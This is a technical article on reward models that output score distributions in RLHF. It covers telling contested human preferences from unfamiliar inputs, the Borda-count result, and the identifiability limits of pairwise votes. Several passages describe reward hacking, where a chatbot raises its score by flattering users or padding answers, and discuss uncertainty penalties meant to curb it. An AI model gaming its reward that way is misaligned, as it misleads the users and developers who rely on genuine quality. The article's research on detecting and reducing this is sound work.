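# Reward models that output distributions: telling contested human preferences from unfamiliar inputs

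## Two reasons a reward model can be unsure

A reward model scores an AI system's answers to prompts. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots to do what people want. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model learns from many such choices to give preferred answers higher scores, and a training algorithm then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well.

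Most reward models give each answer a single number, which does not show whether people disagree about the answer or the model lacks the knowledge to judge it. These two cases call for different responses. Some newer models output a probability distribution over scores, or use several reward functions, so that developers can tell the two apart.

### How choices become scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how paired comparisons come out. In *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B on prompt x is

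P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

When several people have judged a pair, the loss takes the more general form −s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p), where s is the vote share, the fraction of annotators who preferred A, and p is the model's predicted probability that A is preferred. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses this form in its theoretical analysis. The loss is lowest when p equals s, so if six annotators in ten choose A, training pushes A's score lead toward log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41.

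Developers usually discard s by taking a majority vote and recording A as the winner, which replaces 0.6 with 1. A six-to-four split then looks the same as ten to nil, and the loss on that pair keeps falling however far the two scores move apart. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) give the example of preferences of 0.51 and 0.99, which both become the same hard label. They attribute this to the Bradley–Terry loss, but the labels seem the more likely cause, since the same loss works with a vote share as its target.

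In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two public datasets and found that annotators disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Reward models that they trained on majority labels preferred one answer about as decisively on these contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. Training on every vote separately, which is mathematically equivalent to training on the vote share, did not fix this. The data therefore has to include the votes, but a model must also learn to recognise from the text which pairs divide people.

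Vote shares are crude. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) computed them from four public datasets with several annotations per comparison: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. MultiPref has four annotators per pair. If a large population is evenly split on a pair, four people drawn from it will still vote unanimously one time in eight, and will split two against two only three times in eight.

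Errors in a reward model's scores do more damage than errors in an ordinary classifier, because training pushes the chatbot toward whatever scores high. The result is reward hacking, in which the score goes up but the answers do not get better. Hahami and colleagues list flattering the user and padding answers among its known forms. They explain that optimisation tends to move the chatbot toward answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the scores are least reliable. A common defence is to lower an answer's score when the reward model is unsure about it. Whether this is sensible depends on what the model is unsure about.

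### The same 0.5 for different reasons

One of the prompts in MultiPref asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Zhang and colleagues use the pair to illustrate disagreement over length. Suppose half of all annotators prefer the long answer and half the short one. A reward model that has learned this split predicts a 0.5 probability that an annotator will prefer the long answer, and another thousand votes would not change that prediction. Somebody has to decide whose taste the chatbot should follow, or whether it should adapt to each user.

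Now suppose that a user asks a question in Georgian, and that the reward model's training data contained no Georgian. The model may have nothing to go on in telling two answers apart, score them about equally and again predict 0.5. Georgian speakers might agree to a person that one of the answers is wrong. Deciding whose view counts would be beside the point here. The developer needs comparisons in Georgian, and until those exist should not lean on the scores. (Nothing guarantees 0.5 on an unfamiliar input, either. The model can just as well produce a large and baseless lead for one answer, which is worse, since it looks like knowledge.)

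The coincidence also appears in experiments. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked a language model to predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from descriptions that ranged from uninformative to very informative. With no information, the model predicted an even split across the faces, which is also the right prediction for a die known to be fair. Asking the model for its confidence did not help, because its stated confidence averaged 90.9 out of 100 when it had no information and 14.8 when the description was so informative that its prediction error was close to zero.

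*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes that software for reading facial expressions should defer on faces that people read differently and reject images unlike its training data. A single threshold on one score does not separate these two kinds of image. Two scores did better, but they overlapped considerably. The score meant to capture the model's lack of knowledge had a rank correlation of 0.59 with human disagreement, compared with 0.66 for the score meant to capture that disagreement.

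### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians call the uncertainty in the necklace case aleatoric, meaning that it comes from variation in the labels themselves and more data of the same kind would not remove it. The Georgian case involves epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove because it comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Lail measures a model's error as the distance between its predicted distribution of labels and the true one, so a reward model has zero error on an evenly contested comparison if it predicts an even split.

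The usual way to separate the two quantities starts from entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a choice between two answers,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With base-2 logarithms, as in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), the unit is the bit. H is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches 1 bit, its maximum, at p = 0.5. Next take an ensemble: several models trained for the same task, whose disagreement stands in for what the data have left open. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), which credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising the split in 2018, gives

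entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

The left side is total uncertainty. The average entropy is the aleatoric part, the unpredictability that would remain if one knew which model was right. The mutual information is the epistemic part, how much one would learn about the next vote by finding out which model is right. In practice, one computes it by subtracting the average entropy from the total uncertainty.

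If four models each predict 0.5, their average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the epistemic part is 0. If the four instead predict 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, the average and the total uncertainty stay the same, but each prediction has an entropy of only about 0.29 bits (0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074).

| Predictions of the four models | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
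|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.29 bit | 0.71 bit |

A developer who saw only the average would treat these cases alike. The decomposition distinguishes them only if the models disagree on unfamiliar inputs. If four reward models were all trained on the same English data and all output 0.5 for the Georgian prompt, the formula counts the uncertainty as aleatoric, and the prompt appears to be one on which people's preferences differ.

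In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) question whether mutual information is a good measure of epistemic uncertainty, and whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to a total. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists known faults of mutual information, including that it does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. For example, a belief spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1 is a natural way to represent knowing nothing, but it yields only 0.28 bit of epistemic uncertainty, compared with 0.71 bit for the four models in two confident camps.

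*An Isotropic Approach* prefers to split the variance of the label, treating the average of p(1 − p) as aleatoric and the variance of p across models as epistemic. For the two camps, these are 0.05 and 0.20, which add up to 0.25. This split may have better formal properties, but it ranks these two cases in the same order, since the epistemic part is only 0.08 for the evenly spread belief. More worryingly, the paper cites a result from Tomov and colleagues (2025) that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty fall to near-random performance once aleatoric uncertainty is substantial, as it is in contested comparisons.

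### Three things called reward variance

So far the uncertainty has concerned a vote. Many researchers work with the variance of the reward instead, and they use the term for different quantities. Lail sets these out in one formula for numerical ratings:

variance of a new rating = error within a person + spread across people + uncertainty about the average

Suppose that, given unlimited care, half the annotators would rate an answer 3 out of 10 and half would rate it 7. The variance across people is 4. If each annotator's ratings vary by about one point between occasions, that adds 1. If the model's estimate of the population's average could be off by about half a point, that adds 0.25. The total is 5.25, and more ratings of this answer shrink only the last term. Separating the other two requires repeated ratings by the same person because, as Lail notes, with one rating each, nobody can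 distinguish variation in a person's own ratings from disagreement between people.

In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) train a model to output a mean and a variance for each answer. They call the variance aleatoric and intend it to cover both differences between people and changes in one person's mood and context. Zhang and colleagues want their variance to show the spread across users. *RewardUQ* assumes that the reward is a fixed function and only the vote is random, so any variance in the reward reflects the model's lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues also need a variance that tracks epistemic uncertainty, because they subtract a multiple of it from the score. Subtracting a variance across people instead would lower an answer's score because people disagreed about it, even if the model understood the answer well.

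*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) computes one standard deviation across an ensemble and another across human annotations, then uses both in a single adjustment of the score. Lou and colleagues also measure ensemble disagreement separately, but they say the two sources of uncertainty are hard to distinguish, and they filter out data with high uncertainty from either. This is defensible if the aim is clean training data, but it also removes the comparisons on which people disagree.

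### Why votes split

An even vote can have causes other than a real difference of views. Annotators may disagree in a stable way, so that each would give the same verdict next week, but they may also choose erratically, or think the answers equally good and pick one because the form requires it. Siththaranjan and colleagues group diverse annotators and noisy decisions together under "hidden context", which is anything that affects a choice but is not given to the reward model. In their formal model, a person who values two answers equally chooses each with probability one half.

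Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement is stable. They sorted samples of contested comparisons by apparent cause and found that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% in the MultiPref sample and 24% in the HelpSteer2 sample. But the researchers inferred these causes themselves, with moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6), and did not ask any annotator to judge the same pair twice.

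Studies that ask people the same question twice find a lot of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and the task was unusual for annotation because the answers drew on the participants' personal histories. But the size of the effect is in line with other work. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a finding that in four language tasks, about 25% of responses were inconsistent. If everyone picked their usual answer four times in five, independently on each occasion, retests would agree 68% of the time, and two people with identical tastes would disagree in 32% of comparisons. Some of the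 apparent differences in taste in MultiPref could be this kind of noise.

The noise also doesn't simply average out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe an annotator who rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, presumably because people have no preferences about a greeting. In ratings of how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Dropping the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They also point out that retesting doesn't detect differences in how annotators interpret a question. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass every retest, and the remedy for their disagreement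 is a clearer question.

Ties are easier to deal with, because a form can include them as an answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants answered "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments (18%). Without that option, they would have had to pick a side. Even when annotators record a tie, a reward model may not reproduce it. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie, Zhang and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model of the time, gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.76.

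## Reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores

When annotators disagree, a reward model that gives each answer a single score combines their votes by a rule the developer never chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues identified this rule and proposed using distributions of scores to detect when it matters. Others have since built on the idea, using different distributions and interpreting the spread in different ways. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) still object in *PRISM* that standard reward models compress diverse human judgments.

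### Hidden context and the Borda count

In the formal model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, an answer A has a utility u(A, z), its worth given the hidden context z. This context can include the annotator's identity, passing errors of judgment, the labelling instructions or the day of the week. The annotator picks the answer with the higher utility. Without z, the reward model can learn only how often one answer in a pair beats the other across contexts.

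The motivating example is a company whose chatbot helps high school students with college admissions. The company asks its customers, among other things, whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This makes the chatbot slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who need the grant to afford college.

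For example, suppose 80% of customers have high incomes, and including the information is worth −1 to each of them and +10 to everyone else. The average utility of including it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, which favours inclusion, but customers would vote 80 to 20 against it.

With only two answers, the rule is a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more answers, ordinary preference learning ranks them by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that annotators prefer it to another answer. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give any answer any score.

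The argument is short. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

sum over other answers C of σ(r(A) − r(C)) = sum over other answers C of P(A preferred to C)

(A small extra term appears if the training also penalises large scores.) An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance of beating each rival, so it has more predicted wins in total. Sorting answers by score therefore gives the same order as sorting them by actual wins.

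This can rank an answer first even when a majority prefers another. In one of the paper's examples, answer A has a utility of 10 for 60% of annotators and 0 for the rest. Answer B has a utility of 3 for 90% of annotators, including everyone who likes A, and 1 for the rest. Answer C has a utility of 2 for everyone. A has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C), and 60% of annotators prefer it to each of the others. But the reward model ranks B first, because B beats C by 90 votes to 10 and so wins 65% of its comparisons on average, against 60% for A.

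Annotators could manipulate the ranking by misreporting their preferences. In the same example, if the 60% who like A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 35% and A would come first. This weakness of the Borda count is well known in voting theory.

Equivalently, the rule replaces each person's utility for an answer with the answer's percentile in that person's ranking of all the answers, then averages the percentiles. A low-income student can rank the answer about the grant no higher than first, however much the grant matters to them. Whether this is a fault depends on the setting. Siththaranjan and colleagues think an average of utilities might serve the students better, but warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The two rules rank answers the same way when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer,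 but they can differ when it affects some answers much more than others.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a remedy. The first step is to detect answers whose utility depends on the hidden context. To do this, the reward model outputs a distribution of utilities for each answer, meant to cover how the answer's utility varies with that context. A developer can then examine the answers with wide distributions or lower their scores.

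Their mean-and-variance model uses a Gaussian. The network has two outputs per answer. The first is the mean, m, and a function that is always positive turns the second into a standard deviation, d. If the scores of two answers are independent draws from their Gaussians, the difference between the draws is also Gaussian, with mean m₁ − m₂ and variance d₁² + d₂². The chance that the difference is above zero is

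P(first preferred to second) = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(d₁² + d₂²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. When an annotator preferred the first answer, the loss is −log of this probability.

Suppose two answers have means 1 and 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the denominator is √0.5, about 0.71, and the predicted preference is Φ(1.41) = 0.92. If the second answer's standard deviation is 2, the denominator grows to 2.06 and the prediction falls to Φ(0.49) = 0.69, even though the means are the same. A Bradley–Terry model could produce this drop only by moving the two scores closer, which would also change how both answers compare with every other answer.

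The categorical model drops the Gaussian. It has ten outputs, which a softmax function turns into probabilities p₁ to p₁₀ on ten evenly spaced utilities between 0 and 1. The predicted preference comes from going through every combination of one utility for the first answer and one for the second:

P(first preferred to second) = sum over i and j of pᵢ(first) × pⱼ(second) × w(i, j)

where w is 1 if the first utility is higher, 1/2 if they are equal and 0 if it is lower. The loss is again −log of this probability. These distributions can have two peaks, so an answer can have half its probability near 0 and half near 1. To keep training stable, the researchers added a small bonus for spread-out distributions. Some of the width in this model may therefore come from the bonus and not from the annotators.

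Both models draw the two scores independently, as if a different person had rated each answer, but in the theory one annotator with one context judges both. If half the annotators are lenient and rate the answers 8 and 7, while the other half are strict and rate them 3 and 2, everyone prefers the first answer. Independent draws from the same ratings favour it only 75% of the time, because a strict rating of the first answer is sometimes compared with a lenient rating of the second. To predict the unanimous vote, the model has to learn distributions that overlap far less than the ratings do. The learned spread therefore captures, at best, only the part of people's disagreement that changes which answer they prefer.

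### A test in which the split is known

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data. Each alternative is a number a between 0 and 1, and a fair coin flip determines the hidden context. If a is below 0.8, the utility is a regardless of the flip. If a is 0.8 or higher, the utility is either 2a or 0, depending on the flip.

The average utility of each alternative a is a, so a method that recovered averages would produce a straight line. The Borda count instead climbs to about 0.9 just below the threshold at 0.8, then drops to 0.45 at the threshold, because an alternative above 0.8 wins only half its comparisons with those below. An alternative at 0.9 therefore has the same Borda count as one at 0.4. The utilities learned by ordinary preference learning followed the Borda count closely, as the theorem predicts, while the distributional models gave wide distributions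 to the alternatives above 0.8.

The votes in this test show how a model can learn a spread from choices alone. An alternative at 0.9 wins half its comparisons with alternatives near 0.1 and half with those near 0.7. No single score can explain this, because it would have to equal the scores of both groups, yet alternatives near 0.7 always beat those near 0.1. A very wide distribution can explain it, because it gives roughly even odds against each group.

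That evidence is harder to get in practice. In the chatbot dataset that the researchers used next, each conversation has only two candidate answers, so the model has to infer the pattern from similar answers to other prompts. Even so, the method attributed more of the variation to hidden context when the votes pooled two labelling objectives.

Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their method does not try to model uncertainty from limited data, and that its distributions need not shrink to a point even with infinite data. In the terms of the previous section, they aim to model aleatoric uncertainty. Neither loss trains the network to output a wide distribution for an unfamiliar input, such as a prompt in Georgian. The network will still output a standard deviation for that prompt, but it is as much an extrapolation as the mean.

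### The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, claim more for a very similar design. Their model, PURM, also gives each answer a Gaussian, and they present its uncertainty estimate as covering both inconsistent labels and unfamiliar inputs. Training on a pair works as follows:

1. A language model reads the prompt with one answer. One output head gives the mean m₁ and another gives the logarithm of the standard deviation d₁. The same network then produces m₂ and d₂ for the other answer.
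2. The difference between the two rewards, z, has a Gaussian distribution with mean m₁ − m₂ and standard deviation √(d₁² + d₂²).
3. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first answer is the average of σ(z) over this Gaussian. The average has no convenient formula, so the program draws random values of z and averages σ(z) over them. It builds each draw by taking a standard normal number, multiplying it by the standard deviation and adding the mean, which lets the training adjust both quantities.
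4. The loss is −log of the predicted probability of the choice that the annotator made.

The sigmoid in step 3 is the main difference from the mean-and-variance model. In that model, two answers with no spread produce a certain win for the one with the higher mean. In PURM they produce the ordinary Bradley–Terry prediction, and any spread pulls the prediction further toward 0.5. For answers with means 1 and 0, the two models predict:

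| Standard deviations | Mean-and-variance model | PURM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 and 2 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

PURM learns how wide to make each distribution without being given target widths. The width comes from the curvature of the sigmoid, which is concave above zero and convex below it. By Jensen's inequality, averaging a concave function over a spread of values gives less than the function's value at the mean, and averaging a convex function gives more. If the answer the annotator chose already has the higher mean, the Gaussian for z is centred on the concave part, so a wider spread lowers the predicted probability and raises the loss. Training then narrows both distributions. If the chosen answer has the lower mean, the Gaussian is centred on the convex part, and widening it lowers the loss.

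(Any Gaussian reaches over both parts of the curve, so Jensen's inequality does not quite settle the matter. But the two parts mirror each other around zero, and more of the Gaussian always lies on the side of its mean, so that side decides the direction.)

With the figures above, going from no spread to standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.44 when a lead of 1 is correct, and lowers it from 1.31 to 1.04 when the lead is wrong. Sun and colleagues describe this as the model growing more confident where it is right and less confident where it is wrong. The mean-and-variance model has the same property, since dividing a negative lead by a larger number brings the prediction closer to 0.5.

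This may not produce a good measure of disagreement. On a pair where six annotators in ten chose the first answer, six votes lower the spread and four raise it. These effects cancel once the predicted probability reaches 0.6, whatever the spread is. If the two means are equal, the prediction is 0.5 at any spread, so an even vote doesn't change the spread.

Having only one label per pair is also a problem because a network large enough to memorise the labels will eventually get every training pair right, and from then on training lowers the predicted variance for each pair. A wrong prediction raises the variance in the same way whether the pair is contested, the label is a mistake, or the network has not yet learned the relevant distinction.

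Adding the second head did not make PURM worse at ranking answers. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, Sun and colleagues report 84.2% overall accuracy for PURM, compared with 82.9% for a Bradley–Terry model and 84.8% for the average of five Bradley–Terry models. These figures use only the means, so they don't measure whether the spreads are right.

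### What PURM's overlap score measures

PURM does not use the standard deviation as its measure of uncertainty. Sun and colleagues argue that a standard deviation means little without knowing how far apart the rewards are. A standard deviation of 2 is large if most answers score between 0 and 1, and small if their scores run from −50 to 50. They therefore measure how much an answer's distribution overlaps with those of other answers, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. For two Gaussians it is

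overlap = √(2d₁d₂ / (d₁² + d₂²)) × exp(−(m₁ − m₂)² / (4(d₁² + d₂²)))

The first factor compares the widths and the second compares the means. Each equals 1 when the two values it compares are equal. An answer's uncertainty is its average overlap with many other answers.

Two identical distributions have an overlap of 1 whatever their width, because d cancels out of the first factor and the second is exp(0). Some other cases:

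| Means | Standard deviations | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.000004 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 2 | 0.65 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 10 | 0.32 |

The uncertainty score therefore depends heavily on how close an answer's mean is to the means of the other answers. A mediocre answer among many similar ones gets high uncertainty even if the model has learned its quality precisely, while an answer with an extreme mean gets low uncertainty. This is worrying in a defence against reward hacking, because an unfamiliar answer with a large and baseless mean score would count as certain.

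In the last row of the table, widening one answer's distribution from 0.5 to 10 while the other stays at 0.5 cuts their overlap from 1 to 0.32. So if most answers have narrow distributions, an answer the model is exceptionally unsure about can appear less uncertain than the rest.

The uncertainty score also depends on the comparison answers, which include answers to other prompts. PURM's loss only compares two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to both means on one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. However, it could move both distributions away from those of the other answers and bring their overlap with them close to zero. A neural network's offsets will not be random, but training does not control them directly. In reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues compare each new answer with a running list of up to a million recent ones, so the same answer can receive a different uncertainty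 later in training.

The score may still be useful. Sun and colleagues report that it responds to both flipped labels and unfamiliar text, and that it works better than the standard deviation as a penalty during training. But because the score mixes the widths with the positions of the means, a developer cannot tell from it alone why an answer looks uncertain.

### Shapes that a Gaussian cannot take

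A Gaussian is symmetric around a single peak. In the previous section's example, half the annotators would rate an answer 3 out of 10 and half would rate it 7. A Gaussian fitted to those ratings peaks at 5, a rating that nobody would give.

A Gaussian fits lopsided opinions just as poorly. If 90% of people would rate an answer 8 and 10% find it offensive and would rate it 1, the mean is 7.3 and the standard deviation is 2.1. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation puts about 10% of its probability above 10, the top of the scale, and only about 0.1% at 1 or below, although 10% of people would rate the answer 1.

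*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) estimates quantiles, which avoids choosing the distribution's shape in advance. The 0.9 quantile of a set of ratings is the value that nine ratings in ten fall below. The estimate is trained with a lopsided loss, in which a rating one point above the estimate adds 0.9 and a rating one point below adds 0.1. This loss is lowest when nine-tenths of the ratings lie below the estimate. The model predicts 19 such quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and safety. For the answer rated 3 or 7, the lower quantiles would be near 3 and the upper ones near 7, and the jump between them would show that the raters split into two groups.

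Unlike the models above, this one learns its distributions from numerical ratings. Dorka uses votes only in a second stage, to train a small network that computes each attribute's weight from the prompt. This stage applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the mean of the combined distribution and keeps the quantiles fixed.

Combining the attributes' distributions loses some detail. Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but the formula averages the attributes' quantiles instead of pooling their probabilities. If an answer's helpfulness scores are tightly clustered near 0.9, its harmlessness scores are tightly clustered near 0.1, and the two attributes have equal weight, a true mixture would have a peak near each value. Averaging the quantiles gives about 0.5 at every quantile level, so the result has a single narrow peak and no longer shows the conflict between the attributes. The result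 can have two peaks only if they already exist within the attributes that carry most of the weight.

The meaning of the spread is also uncertain here. Dorka says that the method models aleatoric uncertainty, and leaves training on raw, conflicting annotations of the same answers to future work. Without several ratings of each answer, the quantiles show how ratings vary among answers that the network represents similarly. That variation will include both disagreement between people and real differences in quality that the quantile layers miss because they are linear functions of features from a frozen language model. A better model could remove the part of the spread that comes from these missed differences.

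The quantile model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a model of similar design that predicts one number per attribute. Dorka suspects the gain comes from better handling of conflicting annotations, but it is small and the benchmark does not isolate that cause.

Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, return to learning from votes but allow a more general distribution. They treat an answer's quality as a random variable on a bounded interval, and the network learns its probability density. The predicted preference for one answer over another is the probability that a random draw from the first answer's density exceeds an independent draw from the second's. This is close to a continuous version of the categorical model. The density can be skewed or have several peaks and, unlike the Gaussian for the offensive answer,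 it cannot extend past the ends of the scale.

Chen and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case. If the quality of each answer follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with the same fixed shape, the chance that one draw beats another is exactly the sigmoid of the difference between their distributions' positions. This requires dropping the bounds on quality, since a Gumbel variable has none. An ordinary reward model can therefore be seen as already assigning each answer a distribution, with all answers assumed to be equally uncertain.

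Votes show which of two answers is better but not whether either is good. To address this, Chen and colleagues add a training step called Region Flooding Tuning, which uses labels of an answer's quality level to shift its score distribution into the matching part of the scale. They report accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, and evidence that the scores reflect absolute quality as well as rank. But this step could hide disagreement. If a contested answer has a single quality label, concentrating its probability in one region removes the spread that would have shown people were divided.

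## What pairwise votes can and cannot reveal

A Gaussian reward model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer and has to learn both from votes, which usually do not determine them. Asking more people about the same pair, or asking the same person twice, would supply some of the missing information, but comparisons cannot supply all of it.

### One comparison fixes one probability

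Suppose 76% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The Gaussian model predicts this vote from the gap between the means, divided by √(d₁² + d₂²). A gap of 1 with both standard deviations at 1 gives Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. A gap of 3 with both standard deviations at 3 gives Φ(3/√18), which is also 0.76. The loss depends only on the predicted probability, so it cannot favour either solution, and more votes on this pair would only make the figure of 76% more precise. (PURM has a similar problem, although its sigmoid rules out an exact rescaling. It predicts about 0.73 for a gap of 1 with no spread, and also for a gap of 2.84 with both standard deviations at 3.)

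Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of a model of scores. They argue that a set of comparisons encodes the probability of preferring one answer to another, for each prompt and pair of answers. They prove that Bradley–Terry training brings the predicted probabilities as close as it can to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. A pair that never occurs has no weight, so the guarantee does not extend to unfamiliar inputs.

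### Shift and scale are free for every prompt

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that a Gaussian reward model predicts the same votes if the same constant is added to every mean, or if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same positive number. In a Bradley–Terry model, only adding a constant leaves the predictions the same, because the size of the noise is fixed.

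A single shift and a single scale for the whole dataset would do little harm. Doubling every standard deviation, for example, does not change which answers have the widest distributions. But annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, so the constants can differ from prompt to prompt. For any shift b(x) and any positive scale c(x), the replacement

m(x, y) → c(x) · m(x, y) + b(x) and d(x, y) → c(x) · d(x, y)

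leaves every predicted vote unchanged. Multiplying the means and standard deviations on the necklace prompt by ten could make it the most uncertain prompt in the dataset without altering a single prediction. Votes therefore cannot establish which of two prompts has the wider distributions, although a developer looking for contested prompts would want to know exactly that. A trained model does output definite standard deviations, but their relative size across prompts comes from the network's starting weights, its regularisation and its tendency to treat similar text alike.

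These changes do not alter the ratios between the standard deviations of different answers to the same prompt, which is enough for some purposes. For example, if a developer picks the answer with the highest m − k·d, where k sets the size of the penalty, the choice does not depend on b(x) or c(x).

Votes determine these ratios only if each prompt has enough answers. With n answers there are 2n means and standard deviations, and fixing the shift and scale leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives one probability. Two answers therefore give one probability for two unknowns, three give three for four, and four give six for six. Four is the smallest number of answers that could suffice, though more than one solution may still fit the votes. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 show annotators two answers per prompt, which is too few. If all the means are equal, each answer in a pair is equally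 likely to win whatever the standard deviations are, so adding answers doesn't help.

Even four answers can require an unrealistic number of votes. Compare a model whose four answers have means 0, 1, 2 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 with a model whose means are 0, 0.8, 1.8 and 3 and whose standard deviations rise from 0.63 through 0.89 and 1.10 to 1.26. They predict how often the higher-scoring answer wins as follows:

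| Answers compared | Equal standard deviations | Rising standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.760 | 0.767 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.921 | 0.923 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.921 | 0.922 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

The largest difference is 0.007, and detecting it would take more than ten thousand votes on that pair. In general, if the variance rises steadily with the mean, slightly wider gaps between high means and narrower gaps between low ones can hide almost all of the effect. This may help explain why the ordinary Gaussian model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* learned strongly correlated means and standard deviations on HelpSteer2.

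### Two votes on the same pair

The problem of telling disagreement from ignorance arises even without the Gaussian. Suppose a reward model cannot distinguish the pairs in a batch from one another. The batch might be evenly split, with half of all annotators preferring the first answer in every pair. Or it might be unanimous, with all annotators agreeing on each pair, but favouring the first answer in half the pairs and the second in the other half, and the model has not learned which pairs are which. With one vote per pair, half the votes go to the first answer in either case, and the best prediction of the probability that the first answer wins is 0.5, so no method can distinguish the two cases from these votes.

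A second vote on each pair, from a different annotator, reveals it:

| Votes on a pair | Evenly split batch | Unanimous batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both for the first answer | 25% | 50% |
| One for each | 50% | 0% |
| Both for the second answer | 25% | 50% |

Two votes on a pair agree 50% of the time in the evenly split batch and 100% of the time in the unanimous one. More generally, let p be the share of all annotators who prefer the first answer of a given pair. Two annotators both choose that answer with probability p², so

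variance of p across the batch = share of pairs with both votes for the first answer − (share of votes for the first answer)²

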